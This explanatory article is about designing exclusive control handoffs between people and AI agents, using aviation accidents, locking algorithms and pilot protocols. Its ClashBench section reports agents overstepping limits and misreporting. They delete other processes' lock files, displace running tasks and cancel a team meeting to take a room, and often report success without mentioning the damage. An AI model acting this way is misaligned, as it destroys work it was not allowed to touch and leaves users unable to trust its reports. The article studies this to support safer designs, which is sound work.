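# Designing exclusive control handoffs between humans and AI agents

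## What a control handoff is, and how it goes wrong

A control handoff is the transfer, between a person and an automated system, of the right to operate something that either could operate. Pilots make handoffs with autopilots, drivers with cars that can steer themselves, and users with AI agents. An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a task by repeatedly observing, deciding and acting through tools such as a web browser or a command line, often on the same desktop, files and accounts as its user. Most handoffs are uneventful, but the others fail in a few recurring ways, several of which occurred together in a 1991 aviation incident.

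### The Interflug incident at Moscow

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport on autopilot. When the plane was at about 1,550 feet, controllers told the crew to abandon the landing and climb away (a "go-around"). The autopilot began the climb.

Two surfaces on an airliner's tail raise or lower its nose. The larger one, the horizontal stabiliser, tilts slowly as a whole to set the angle at which the aircraft settles (its "trim"). The elevators are smaller flaps along the stabiliser's rear edge, and the pilot moves them by pushing or pulling the control column. On the A310, the autopilot could tilt the stabiliser one way while the pilot moved the elevators the other way.

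The French Bureau Enquetes-Accidents reconstructed the sequence in its report on a later accident at Tahiti. The pilot thought the nose was rising too steeply and pushed the column forward, moving the elevator to 14 degrees nose-down. The autopilot was still engaged and set to fly the go-around, so it tilted the stabiliser to 12 degrees nose-up to restore the climb. The harder the pilot pushed, the further the aircraft fell short of the programmed climb, and the more nose-up trim the autopilot applied, which the pilot then had to push against. As long as the elevator and stabiliser roughly cancelled each other out, the flight path would have given little sign of how far apart they had moved.

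A hard push on the column would normally have disconnected the autopilot, but near the ground it did not. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1994), described the logic on the closely related A300 in a letter to the US aviation regulator. A force of about 33 pounds disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet, but below that height, in landing or go-around mode, no amount of force did. The Interflug aircraft climbed through the threshold with the pilot still pushing, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew now had sole control of an aircraft with its stabiliser far nose-up and its engines at go-around power, which on this type lifts the nose further. Even full elevator could not hold the nose down. The aircraft pitched up, stalled, dived and pitched up again. The French investigators count three stalls, with a recovery at 2.5 g after each. A user-contributed entry, Aviation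 Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991* (2012), lists four, and gives a pitch of 88 degrees and a speed of 30 knots at one point. The pilot recovered by reducing engine power, corrected the trim only afterwards, and landed safely.

According to the NTSB, the crew apparently never realised that they were resisting the autopilot. They had few cues in the cockpit. On the A300, a pilot who trimmed by hand heard a distinctive tone, but when the autopilot moved the stabiliser there was no tone, and the trim wheel turned almost silently. Under the A300 manual, pilots were to fly either by hand or on autopilot and not override the autopilot, with one exception. While the aircraft was locking on to the landing beam, they could use a "supervisory override", adding force to help the autopilot along. The aircraft accepted input from both the pilot and the autopilot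 despite the manual's general rule, and a push that helped the autopilot in one phase of the approach made the two work against each other in another.

Moscow was one of seven events between 1989 and 1994 that the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents grouped together, all with a pilot overriding or contradicting automatic systems that were still running. In the worst, at Nagoya in April 1994, the same opposition of elevator and stabiliser led to a crash that killed 264 people. The investigators chose the seven events because they shared this pattern, so the list doesn't show how often pilots override an autopilot without harm, but it does show that the problem was not limited to one crew. They recommended that the pilot have priority over the automation in all circumstances, with the automation either disconnecting when the pilot contradicts it or clearly announcing the contradiction. The NTSB thought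 that either measure would probably have prevented Nagoya, and noted that Boeing and Douglas autopilots already disconnected in such cases at any altitude. Airbus had offered a modification in 1993 that lowered the A300-600's disconnect threshold to 400 feet, but the NTSB objected that the stabiliser could still run to its limit below that height.

### Control, and the ways of dividing it

Control means the right to change a given resource, such as a vehicle, desktop, file or account. A handoff is any transfer of control between a person and automation. It is a takeover when the person takes control and a handback when the person gives it back. The Interflug pilot attempted a takeover, but the autopilot's logic did not treat it as one. Seconds later, a takeover did occur, without the pilot knowing.

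Much of the vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines comes from the American engineer Thomas Sheridan, who came to it through remote-controlled arms and vehicles. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* how experiments in the 1960s ran into time delay. An operator who steers a distant arm through a delayed picture sees where the arm was, and corrects errors that no longer exist. The operator can stay safe by moving the arm a little, waiting for the picture to catch up, and moving it again. Supervisory control was faster. The person gives the remote machine goals and constraints, and the machine uses its own sensors to carry them out and reports its progress and difficulties. Sheridan named this method after the relation between a human supervisor and a subordinate. It also helped regardless of distance, because the machine could react quickly enough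 to avoid a collision or a dropped object when its operator could not.

Supervisory control describes the person's job. The distinction between shared and traded control concerns timing, and goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. Under traded control, the person supervises between handoffs. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) explains that the person delegates a task, supervises the automation while it works, and occasionally resumes manual control.

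De Winter and colleagues use "shared control" to mean that a human and an automated system perform a task together and congruently, when either could perform it alone in the right conditions. People often use the term more loosely, for any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a human. A steering wheel that applies a gentle torque towards the middle of the lane while the driver keeps hold of it meets the narrower definition. A warning light does not, because the driver still does all the steering. The Moscow incident does not meet it either. Both parties were acting, but the Interflug crew could not sense what the stabiliser was doing, whereas a driver feels the torque and can yield to it or resist it.

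Researchers disagree about whether dividing a task counts as sharing control. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, says that a driver who steers while cruise control manages the speed is sharing control, and calls this form of sharing "partitioning". De Winter and colleagues look at each input separately, so that steering is manual and speed is traded. The second reading is more useful for software. When a user edits a spreadsheet while an agent searches the web, each has exclusive control, meaning sole ability to act, over a different resource, so they can't conflict until the agent opens the spreadsheet.

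### The agent's cycle and its blind interval

An agent that operates a computer works in a loop. The software around the model captures the current state, typically as a screenshot or the text of a file. The model receives this along with its instructions and a record of earlier steps, and produces one action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a replacement for a block of text. The software carries out the action, and the loop repeats. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of 22 agent systems, mentions that OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent use regular screenshots to follow what is on screen.

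An agent that works from screenshots doesn't see changes made between a screenshot and its next action. Suppose an agent is clearing out a folder, and its screenshot shows an obsolete draft on the fourth line. While the model is deciding what to do, the user deletes a file on the second line, and everything below moves up by one. The agent's click on the fourth line now selects the file that used to be fifth. Nothing malfunctioned, but the agent chose its click for a screen that had since changed. This is the same problem as Sheridan's delayed picture, except that the machine is now the one looking at it.

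The next screenshot often corrects the agent's outdated view, but an action can also destroy the evidence of a change. For example, the user might correct a figure in a paragraph, and the agent might then replace the whole paragraph with a version it prepared from the earlier text. The next screenshot would show exactly what the agent expected, and no later one would show that the user had made a correction. Faster models shorten the time between screenshot and action, as does checking the screen again just before acting, but some gap remains. A lock prevents the other party from making changes during that gap by giving one holder the sole right to act.

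An agent can also notice a change and still wrongly undo it. The autopilot at Moscow promptly counteracted the effect of the pilot's push, as it would any disturbance. Similarly, if a user clears a checkbox, an agent could see in the next screenshot that it is empty and tick it again because its instructions say it should be ticked. To avoid this, the system has to detect who made the change as well as what changed. *Shared resource control between human and computer*, a paper on systems such as remotely operated robot arms, describes a planning program that takes this approach. The program monitors the person's actions, recognises when one of them has altered the state of the world it was assuming, warns the operator if an action would undo a goal already achieved, and replans after the intervention.

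Some actions, such as running a script, can also continue for minutes after the agent starts them. If the user presses "stop" during that time, the agent halts but the script may not. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) lists this among the unsolved problems of managing authority, where an agent has to choose whether to act, ask, wait or transfer control while allowing for slow human replies and actions already underway.

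### Four ways a handoff fails

A handoff can go wrong because both parties act at once. In agent software, a user might rewrite a paragraph while the agent pastes its own version over it. In a 1993 accident at Tahiti, according to the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents, the pilot flying a Boeing 747 held the thrust levers at idle while the autothrottle, which had switched itself to go-around mode, pushed them forward. About two seconds before touchdown, one lever slipped out of the pilot's hand, its engine went to full forward thrust, and the aircraft ended up in the lagoon.

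A handoff can fail because neither the human nor the agent acts. For example, an agent stops at a login page to wait for a password while its user waits for the agent to finish. A similar failure happened at Bangalore in 1990, when an Airbus A320 on its final approach changed to a descent mode that left the engines at idle. The pilot, unaware of the change, kept pulling the nose up to hold the path by eye. Neither the pilot nor the autothrottle was supplying the thrust needed to maintain speed, and the automatic go-around came too late to prevent a crash that killed 92 people.

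A handoff can go wrong when the human and the agent act on different assumptions about who is in control. For example, a user might close the chat window thinking this will stop the agent, but the agent keeps sending emails. In a related error called mode confusion, the person knows the automation is on but is wrong about what it is set to do.

A handoff can fail because the new controller is not ready. For example, an agent might hand back a half-finished database migration and ask for help, but the user cannot tell which steps have already run. Mirsky and colleagues argue that escalating to a person achieves nothing if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to respond.

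One of these failures can cause another. At Moscow, a false belief about who was flying led the crew and the autopilot to act at the same time. Their conflicting actions left the aircraft badly out of trim, and the autopilot then abruptly handed it to an unprepared crew. If the autopilot had disconnected at the first firm push, the stabiliser would have had little time to move and the crew would have taken over a nearly normal aircraft. A remedy for one failure can also make another more likely. A lock prevents simultaneous action, but if its holder is idle, it stops the other party from stepping in.

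### Driving automation at SAE Levels 2 and 3

Much of the evidence on takeovers comes from cars, and it covers two different jobs for the driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and step in whenever something goes wrong, even without a warning. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may stop watching the road but must stay able to take over when the system asks.

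The practical difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is who has to spot the problem. In Level 3 experiments, researchers measure response time from the takeover request, a signal from the automation asking the person to take control. At Level 2, the equivalent time starts when the automation errs, so it includes how long the driver takes to notice. Noticing can take a while because people who monitor for rare events detect fewer of them as time goes on (the vigilance decrement). De Winter and colleagues, who class Level 3 as traded control, cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over at that level. Those times would underestimate how long people take to respond when a system gives no warning.

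Agent products give users both jobs, sometimes within one session. Operator has a "watch mode" for sensitive places such as email and financial sites, where the user must supervise directly. This is Level 2 work, and Feng and colleagues compare it with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, whose drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel but may still stop paying attention. An agent that runs in the background and notifies the user when it needs a password looks more like Level 3, but only to the extent that it recognises the situations it cannot handle and asks in time. A user who gets sensible requests at login pages has good reason to look away between them, and will then miss any mistake the agent makes without asking. The Level 2 evidence is a better guide to those mistakes, even if the product feels like Level 3.

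## Locks that let only one party act, and whether agents respect them

Programmers have used locks since the 1960s to stop programs from interfering with each other, and most of what they learned applies to a person and an agent sharing a desktop. But many of those locks work only if every program leaves locked resources alone, which AI agents often fail to do.

### Mutual exclusion

Edsger Dijkstra posed the problem of mutual exclusion in *Solution of a Problem in Concurrent Programming Control* (1965). Several computers each repeat a cycle of work that includes a "critical section", and no two of them may be in their critical sections at the same time. They communicate only through a shared memory, which handles one read or write at a time. Leslie Lamport, in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms* (2021), traces the problem's practical importance to an operating system Dijkstra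 was building, in which two processes might try to print on the same printer at once.

Dijkstra set four conditions for a solution. No computer could have permanent priority over another. The method had to work at any relative speeds, even if they kept changing. A computer that stopped outside its critical section must not block the others. The computers must never be able to hold each other up forever, like people at a door each insisting the other go first. The condition about speed matters most for handoffs. Lamport credits Dijkstra with seeing that a "process" could stand for things as different in speed as computers, printers and humans.

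Dijkstra's algorithm builds on a simple protocol, shown here with two parties. Suppose a person and an agent each have a flag that both can see. Whoever wants to act raises their own flag, then looks at the other one, and acts only if it is down. They can't both be acting, because whichever of them raised a flag last would have seen the other flag already up. But if they raise their flags at the same moment, each waits for the other, which is a deadlock. To break it, one of them has to lower their flag. The agent could do this, wait for the person's flag to come down, and then start again.

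A good lock guarantees that at most one party holds it and that every party that asks will eventually get a turn. Dijkstra's algorithm guaranteed a single holder and ensured that some waiting process would always get in. But one process could enter repeatedly while another waited forever, which programmers now call starvation. Eight months later, Donald Knuth published the first algorithm to rule out starvation for any number of processes.

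A person and an agent need different guarantees. A person who reaches for the mouse should get control almost at once, but an agent can wait an hour without much harm, as long as it reports that it is waiting. If the agent always lowers its flag when both want control, the person has permanent priority, which Dijkstra's first condition forbids. A busy person can then keep the agent waiting indefinitely.

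The critical section also has to cover the gap between the agent's screenshot and its action, so the agent needs to take the lock before the screenshot and keep it until the action finishes. The agent therefore holds the lock while the model decides what to do, which is often the longest part of the cycle.

### Leases and fencing tokens

Dijkstra's problem assumes that a process never stops inside its critical section, but agents do stop there, for example when the program crashes, the network fails or someone closes the laptop. An ordinary lock would then stay with a holder that can never release it.

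*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) uses a time limit to keep a crashed holder from blocking everyone else indefinitely. It defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. In the system it describes, workstations kept local copies of files from a central server. While a workstation held a lease on a file, the server would not let anyone change that file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation had crashed, the server waited for the lease to expire and then made the change. Several workstations could hold leases on the same file because they were only reading it. A lease used for exclusive control has a single holder, but its time limit also lets others proceed if that holder crashes.

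A short lease means a short wait after a crash, but the holder has to renew it more often. Gray and Cheriton found that short terms cost little in their system. With a term of ten seconds, the server's total load was within 5% of what it would have been if leases never expired. They also found that the holder can use less time than the server grants. If the server grants a term $t_s$, the holder can safely rely on only

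$$t_c = \max(0,\ t_s - (m_{prop} + 2m_{proc}) - \varepsilon)$$

where $m_{prop}$ is the time a message takes to travel, $m_{proc}$ is the time each end needs to process it, and $\varepsilon$ allows for disagreement between the two clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow by more than this allowance, the holder may go on acting after the server has given the resource to someone else.

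A language model may take longer than ten seconds to choose an action, so the software around it has to renew the lease while it does. This brings back part of the original problem, because the software can keep renewing the lease indefinitely for an agent that is stuck or waiting for a password. Gray and Cheriton noticed that workstations that renewed early similarly kept extending their leases on files nobody was using. A lease protects against a holder that has died, but protecting against an idle one requires a further rule, such as renewing only if the agent has done something in the last few minutes.

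Leases also fail when the holder is merely late. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that takes a lease, pauses until the lease has expired, and then continues writing, unaware that another program now holds the lease. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't prevent this, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. Even if the program never pauses, the network can delay its request. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

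Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time the lock service grants the lock. The holder attaches its number to every write. The storage system records the highest number it has received and rejects any write with a lower one. A late write from an earlier holder therefore fails, regardless of how long the delay is or how wrong the clocks are. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes an earlier version of this in Google's internal lock service. A Chubby client could ask for a "sequencer", a string containing the lock's name and current number, and send it with each request.

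### A late write, with and without protection

Suppose a user asks an agent to update the phone number on an online delivery form. While the agent is working, the user notices that the street number on the form, 12, should be 21. The agent saves the whole form at once, including the fields it didn't mean to change, and its request is delayed in the network for 50 seconds.

| Time | No lock | Lease alone | Lease and fencing token |
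|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Agent reads the form | Agent gets a 30-second lease and reads the form | Agent gets a 30-second lease with token 7 and reads the form |
| 10 s | Agent sends the form with the new phone number and "12" | Same | Same, with token 7 attached |
| 30 s | Person opens the form | Lease expires and the person gets control | Lease expires and the person gets control with token 8 |
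| 45 s | Person saves "21" | Same | Same, with token 8 attached |
| 60 s | Agent's request arrives and replaces the form | Same | Agent's request arrives and the website refuses it |
| Result | "12" and the new phone number | "12" and the new phone number | "21" and the old phone number |

The lease made no difference to the result because it was valid when the agent sent the form, and the website could not detect that it had since expired. The lease would have helped if the agent had crashed after reading the form, because the person would still have got control at 30 seconds. With the token, the person's correction survives and the agent has to make its change again.

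Suppose the agent responds to the refusal by requesting the lock, receiving token 9, and resending the same form. The token is now current, so the website accepts the form and the street number goes back to 12. A fencing token shows when the sender got control, but not when it last read the form. So after any refusal, the software around the agent should discard the agent's prepared actions and make it read the form again.

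The example also depends on the agent's request arriving after the person has saved. If it had arrived at 40 seconds, the highest token the website had received would still have been 7, so under Kleppmann's rule the website would have accepted the write. The person would then be editing an outdated copy of the form. To prevent this, the lock service can send the new token to the website before it tells the person that they have control.

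### A lock that gives the person priority

The pseudocode below combines a lease, a fencing token and priority for the person. It runs in a gate, a small program that every change to the resource must pass through, and it handles one call at a time.

```
holder = NOBODY;  token = 0;  expiry = 0

acquire(who):
    if now > expiry or (who is PERSON and holder is AGENT):
        holder = who
        token  = token + 1          # earlier tokens stop working
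        expiry = FOREVER if who is PERSON else now + 30 s
        return token
    return BUSY

renew(t):
    if holder is AGENT and t == token and now <= expiry:
        expiry = now + 30 s
        return OK
    return LOST

write(t, change):
    if t != token or now > expiry:
        return REFUSED              # read again before retrying
    apply(change)
    return OK

release(t):
    if t == token:
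        expiry = 0
```

When the person calls `acquire`, the gate takes the lock from the agent without waiting for the lease to end. The agent might still have a write on the way, which a lease alone would not stop, so the gate rejects the agent's token as soon as the person gets a new one. The person waits only for a change that is already being applied, so each change should be short. If the agent has started a long script, the gate can block the script's later changes only if they also go through the gate.

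Gray and Cheriton used a gentler form of priority. While a write was waiting, their server granted no new leases on the file but let existing ones run out. A designer could handle a person's request the same way, letting the agent finish its current lease. This would leave less half-finished work, but a person trying to stop a mistake would have to wait up to 30 seconds while it continued.

The person's hold on the lock has no time limit, because otherwise the agent could start typing again while the person paused to read a page. The gate must also identify the caller by where the request came from, because an agent that could identify itself as the person could take the lock at any time.

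### Which parties the locks in Claude Code and Codex exclude

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can operate a Mac's screen, mouse and keyboard. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, as it stood in October 2026, only one session can do this at a time. A session takes a lock on the whole machine when it first uses the screen. If a second session tries to use the screen, it gets an error naming the session that holds the lock.

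A user can press Escape at any time to stop the current action. Claude Code then brings back the applications it had hidden and returns control to the user, but the session keeps the lock until it exits, even if its task has finished. If the user starts another session, the new one can't use the screen until the old one exits. Keeping the lock may help the interrupted session, which can resume without another agent having rearranged the windows. But it also means that a session can hold the lock while the user controls the desktop.

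The lock has no time limit, so releasing it doesn't depend on clocks. If a session crashes, Claude Code frees the lock once it detects that the process is no longer running. However, a session that freezes while its process is still running would presumably keep the lock.

This lock excludes other Claude sessions but not the user. Anthropic describes no block on the user's mouse and keyboard, so the user can click in the same window where Claude is preparing to click. The only protections are the Escape key and a notification that Claude is using the computer. An agent from another company would have no reason to check for Claude's lock either.

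OpenAI's Codex has a mode that excludes the person. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (May 2026) reported that users could send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate applications on a locked Mac with its screen off. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, when a task needs an application, Codex checks that the request belongs to an active, trusted task and temporarily unlocks the Mac. While it works, it covers every display and blocks local use. If it detects input from the Mac's own keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again and does not unlock it automatically again until someone has unlocked it by hand.

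Touching the keyboard takes control away from Codex, but the person who touched it still has to unlock the Mac to take control. This makes sense when the owner is away, since the person at the desk might be a stranger. Codex also doesn't resume when the typing stops, so an owner who returns and pauses to think won't have to compete with it. The drawback is that accidental input can stop Codex too. A cat on the keyboard would end the session's access to the screen, and the owner might not find out until they came home.

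The exclusion applies only when the Mac was already locked. For ordinary use, OpenAI says users can take over at any time and suggests they keep working elsewhere while Codex runs in the background.

### How often agents override a task that got there first

A lock file on disk is often only a sign that a resource is in use. Any program with sufficient permissions can delete the file or shut down the program that created it. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this in 268 cases where an agent needs something that another task is already using.

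Each case starts with a running task that does measurable work and occupies a resource, such as a database lock, a network port or most of a disk. The researchers then ask the agent to do something that needs the same resource. The agent has the system permissions to stop or change the running task, but nothing tells it who owns the task or whether it may interfere. The researchers checked that the agent's task would succeed if the resource were free, fail or slow down while it was occupied, and succeed again afterwards. Each run took place in a fresh container, an isolated environment on one machine.

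The researchers think an agent should first look for a way to do its job without affecting the existing task. If there is none, it should explain the conflict and let the user decide. They tested 17 models in three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), in 30 combinations. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the existing task failed. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code had the lowest rate, at 25.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max in the same program had the highest, at 61.2%.

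Existing tasks were no safer when they held an explicit lease or lock. The existing task failed while the agent succeeded in 54.5% of those runs, compared with 54.3% of runs involving shared files and settings that an agent could overwrite without getting an error. Agents did deliberately interfere less often when there was a lock (52.5% of runs, against 69.4%). The underlying tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Even the best of the 30 combinations displaced a lock holder in 30.6% of runs.

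The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. In one run, the version-control program Git reported that another process held its lock file, `index.lock`. The agent deleted the file and took over. In another, an agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get a room for eight people, then reported only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

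Deleting a lock file is sometimes correct. Git can leave `index.lock` behind when it crashes, and the usual fix is to remove the abandoned file. An agent may have learned that fix without learning to check first whether the process holding the lock is still running, as it was in ClashBench. A lock that showed its holder and an expiry time would make this mistake harder to excuse, but a large share of agents recognised the conflict and went ahead, which suggests that better labels would solve only part of the problem.

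Instructions had a small effect. The researchers told agents in one sentence that they were in a shared container and should avoid affecting existing processes or workloads. This lowered the rate at which agents succeeded at the other task's expense by 5.85 percentage points, to 38.2%. Telling agents they could stop local processes raised that rate by 6.05 points. Both instructions changed what agents did after noticing the conflict, but made little difference to how often they noticed it.

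Users could not rely on the agent's final report to discover the damage. Xie and colleagues examined runs in which an agent had deliberately interfered and succeeded. In 31.9% of them, the final report announced success without mentioning the conflict or the agent's response to it. The researchers call this "deceptive concealment", but their judge, a language model, looked for an omission from the report, which doesn't establish that the agent meant to mislead anyone. Either way, a report of success gives users no reason to check what else has changed. The instruction to protect existing tasks did not help here either. The share was 32.8% with it and 32.1% without.

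Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and it does not estimate how often such conflicts happen in everyday use. They ran most cases once per combination and let the agents act without the approval that many real products require. For handoffs, the main limitation is that the resource usually belonged to another program. Only 20 cases involved everyday matters such as calendars, reservations and household vehicles, and their rate was lower, at 26.9%. In none of the 268 cases did an agent compete with a person who was typing at the time. Agents might defer more to a visible person than to a background process, but they might also be less likely to notice the person, because someone editing a document often leaves no lock file. ClashBench didn't test which is more likely, but it shows that a lock is weak protection if the agent can remove it.

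### What to enforce outside the model, and what it costs

A lock works only if the agent cannot bypass it. The software that carries out the agent's actions should check the token every time and refuse any action with an old one. The agent should not have permission to delete the lock, issue tokens or shut down another holder, which usually means running it under a separate account with fewer rights. When a person takes control, the system should change the lock directly instead of relying on a message asking the agent to stop, since the ClashBench agents often failed to follow an instruction of that kind. Xie and colleagues call for restricted permissions, isolation, tools that track who owns what, and explicit handoff procedures.

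Google made the opposite choice for Chubby. Its locks are advisory, so they block other attempts to take the same lock but not access to the resource. Burrows gives several reasons. Chubby's locks often protected resources that belonged to other services, and enforcement would have required changes to those services. Administrators sometimes needed to open a locked file to fix a problem. And a faulty or malicious program could do plenty of damage without touching a locked file, so enforcement would have added little.

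These reasons are weaker for AI agents. An agent's actions already pass through the software that runs it, so that software can check the lock without any change to the applications. If the person has priority over the agent, an administrator can still get in when needed. Burrows was also writing about programmers who wrote code to check their locks, whereas an agent may decide mid-task that a lock is an obstacle. The argument about other routes to damage still applies, though. If the agent can run arbitrary commands, a check on its mouse clicks won't stop it from editing the same file through the command line.

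Strict locks can create deadlocks. Suppose one agent holds a spreadsheet and needs the browser, while another holds the browser and needs the spreadsheet. If neither releases what it holds, both wait forever. Dijkstra set this problem as an exam question in 1965, and it is now known as the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and wait for the one on their right, nobody eats. The standard remedies are to take everything needed at once or to take locks in a fixed order, such as always the spreadsheet before the browser. Both are awkward for agents, which often discover what they need halfway through a task. When one of the parties is a person, giving them priority breaks the deadlock because they can take the spreadsheet from the agent, but they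 then have to deal with the agent's half-finished work.

Abandoned locks are harder to handle when a person holds them. An agent's lease can expire, but the person's hold in the pseudocode above lasts until they release it, and people forget to. Someone might take over to type a password, go to lunch, and come back to find that the agent has done nothing for an hour. A reminder on the person's phone would shorten the wait without returning control to the agent unannounced.

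Locks also make people wait when there is no real conflict. Gray and Cheriton called a version of this "false sharing", in which one client has to wait for another's lease on a file that the other isn't using. A lock on a whole desktop does this constantly, because it stops the user from reading email while the agent works on a spreadsheet. Locks on single files or windows reduce the waiting but make deadlock more likely. Giving the agent its own copy of the work also avoids much of the waiting, but requires merging the copies later.

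Where a website can't check tokens, the remaining protection against a late write is to wait for it to arrive before handing over control. If a lock holder failed or became unreachable, Chubby's lock-delay setting kept the lock unavailable for up to a minute so that requests still on their way could arrive before someone else took over. Burrows calls it imperfect, and a request delayed for 90 seconds would still get through. A minute was tolerable for Google's servers, but a person who has just seen an agent fill in the wrong bank account would probably start correcting the form sooner, while the agent's last request might still be on its way.

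## Requesting, confirming and seizing control

A lock records who has control, but the person and the agent also need a way to ask for control, agree to a transfer and confirm that it has happened. The person sometimes also needs to take control without asking. Two pilots in one cockpit have the same needs, and aviation has a standard spoken procedure to meet them.

### The spoken exchange of flight controls

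The procedure appears in *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Many accidents had followed misunderstandings about who was flying, particularly between students and instructors. An instructor who wants the student to fly says "You have the flight controls." The student answers "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats "You have the flight controls."

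The offer stops a pilot from letting go without warning. The pilot who made the offer keeps flying until the other one accepts, which prevents a gap in which nobody flies if, for example, the student is looking at a map and misses the offer. The repetition helps to prevent both from flying at once. Without it, a student who has accepted can't tell whether the instructor heard and let go. The FAA also recommends looking to see that the other pilot has the controls, since someone can say the words without taking hold.

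The section of a U.S. Navy training manual titled *Assuming Control Of The Aircraft* lets either pilot start the exchange. Pilots must say "controls" rather than "it", because "I've got it" could also mean that a pilot has spotted another aircraft or understood an instruction.

After three messages, the instructor still doesn't know whether the student heard the last one. If the student sent a fourth to confirm, the student wouldn't know whether the instructor heard it. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and no number of messages solves it if any of them can get lost. Pilots can look across the cockpit to check. A person and an agent can rely on a gate like the one described for locks, which keeps a single record of who has control. A lost message then can't leave both able to act, though one of them may not know who has control.

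In an emergency, an instructor can take the controls without asking. The FAA tells instructors to do this when necessary and to announce it calmly. It warns that anxious students "can be incredibly strong" and that an instructor gains nothing by having to fight one for control during a recovery.

### Two sidesticks and a priority button

Most large airliners have two control columns that normally move together, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. Airbus airliners from the A320 onwards have two small sidesticks with no mechanical link, so a pilot can't feel the other stick move, and can barely see it.

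FlyByWire, a project that builds a simulated Airbus, explains in its documentation how the aircraft combines the two sticks. It adds their inputs and limits the total to the full deflection of one stick. If $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, each between −1 (fully forward) and 1 (fully back), the aircraft receives

$$\max(-1,\ \min(1,\ a+b)).$$

If one pilot pulls halfway back while the other pushes halfway forward, the inputs cancel out and the aircraft follows neither command. If both pull halfway back, the aircraft receives a full pull. When both sticks are in use, two green lights come on and a recorded voice says "Dual input".

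The warning alerts the pilots to the conflict, but they must resolve it themselves. Each stick has a button that gives its pilot priority and cancels the other pilot's inputs. According to A320Sim's *Sidestick Priority*, a page by flight-simulator enthusiasts, a voice then announces which side has priority, and a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost it. If both pilots press their buttons, the pilot who pressed last gets priority.

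Pilots don't always remember to press the button. On a pilots' forum, Aztec Kid (2001) wrote in *Airbus "Dual Input"* that grabbing the stick is instinctive when a situation needs immediate intervention, but that remembering to press the button "is another matter". That is one pilot's opinion, but Airbus found a similar pattern in 2006. *Dual inputs*, a review by the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, reports Airbus's observation that instinctive reactions to unexpected events produced larger and longer dual inputs than other causes did.

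Linked controls do not prevent the problem either. In May 2022, the co-pilot of an Air France Boeing 777 abandoned a landing at Paris and pulled the nose up quickly. The captain, surprised, pushed it down, and both pilots then worked the controls for 53 seconds. On an ATR 72 descending towards Sydney in 2014, the captain took hold of the controls without saying so while the co-pilot was flying. Their opposing inputs overstressed the aircraft, badly damaged its tail and injured a cabin crew member. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, or ATSB, noted that the design standard required the controls to be strong enough for dual inputs, but did not require designers to consider how such inputs would affect control of the aircraft.

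Announcing a takeover does not guarantee exclusive control. On another ATR 72, in French Polynesia in 2022, both pilots kept making inputs after the captain had said he was taking the controls. The BEA considers spoken announcements fragile in fast-moving, stressful situations and thinks the industry underestimates how often dual inputs happen. In 2022, an airline's flight data showed 0.4 cases per 1,000 flights on its 777s, close to the 0.44 it recorded for its Airbus fleet. Pilots reported a smaller share of the 777 cases, perhaps because those aircraft had no warning to prompt a report.

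### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) records that the co-pilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls" and the other acknowledged it. The exchange was clear, but the pilot who took control pulled the nose up too far, and within a minute the aircraft was approaching a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

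The co-pilot in the left-hand seat noticed the climb and several times asked the right-seat pilot, whose stick inputs were causing it, to descend. The BEA points out that one pilot can't easily observe the other's inputs, and that flying in cloud at night made the aircraft's attitude harder to monitor.

At 2:11:37, the left-seat pilot said "controls to the left", took priority and moved the stick fully left. The right-seat pilot took priority back almost immediately, without saying anything, and also held the stick fully left. The investigators couldn't explain this takeover. By the time the right-seat pilot said "go ahead you have the controls" about two minutes later, both pilots were already making inputs. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

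The aircraft stalled while one pilot had undisputed control, before the struggle over the controls began, and by 2:12 only a crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. Still, the accident shows that a takeover can fail when the other party can reverse it at once. Airbus has reason to let either pilot override the other, since either might be making a mistake or be incapacitated. But if an agent and its user shared a button that always gave control to whoever pressed it last, the agent could undo every takeover. This is another reason to let the user keep the lock until they release it.

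### A protocol for a person and an agent

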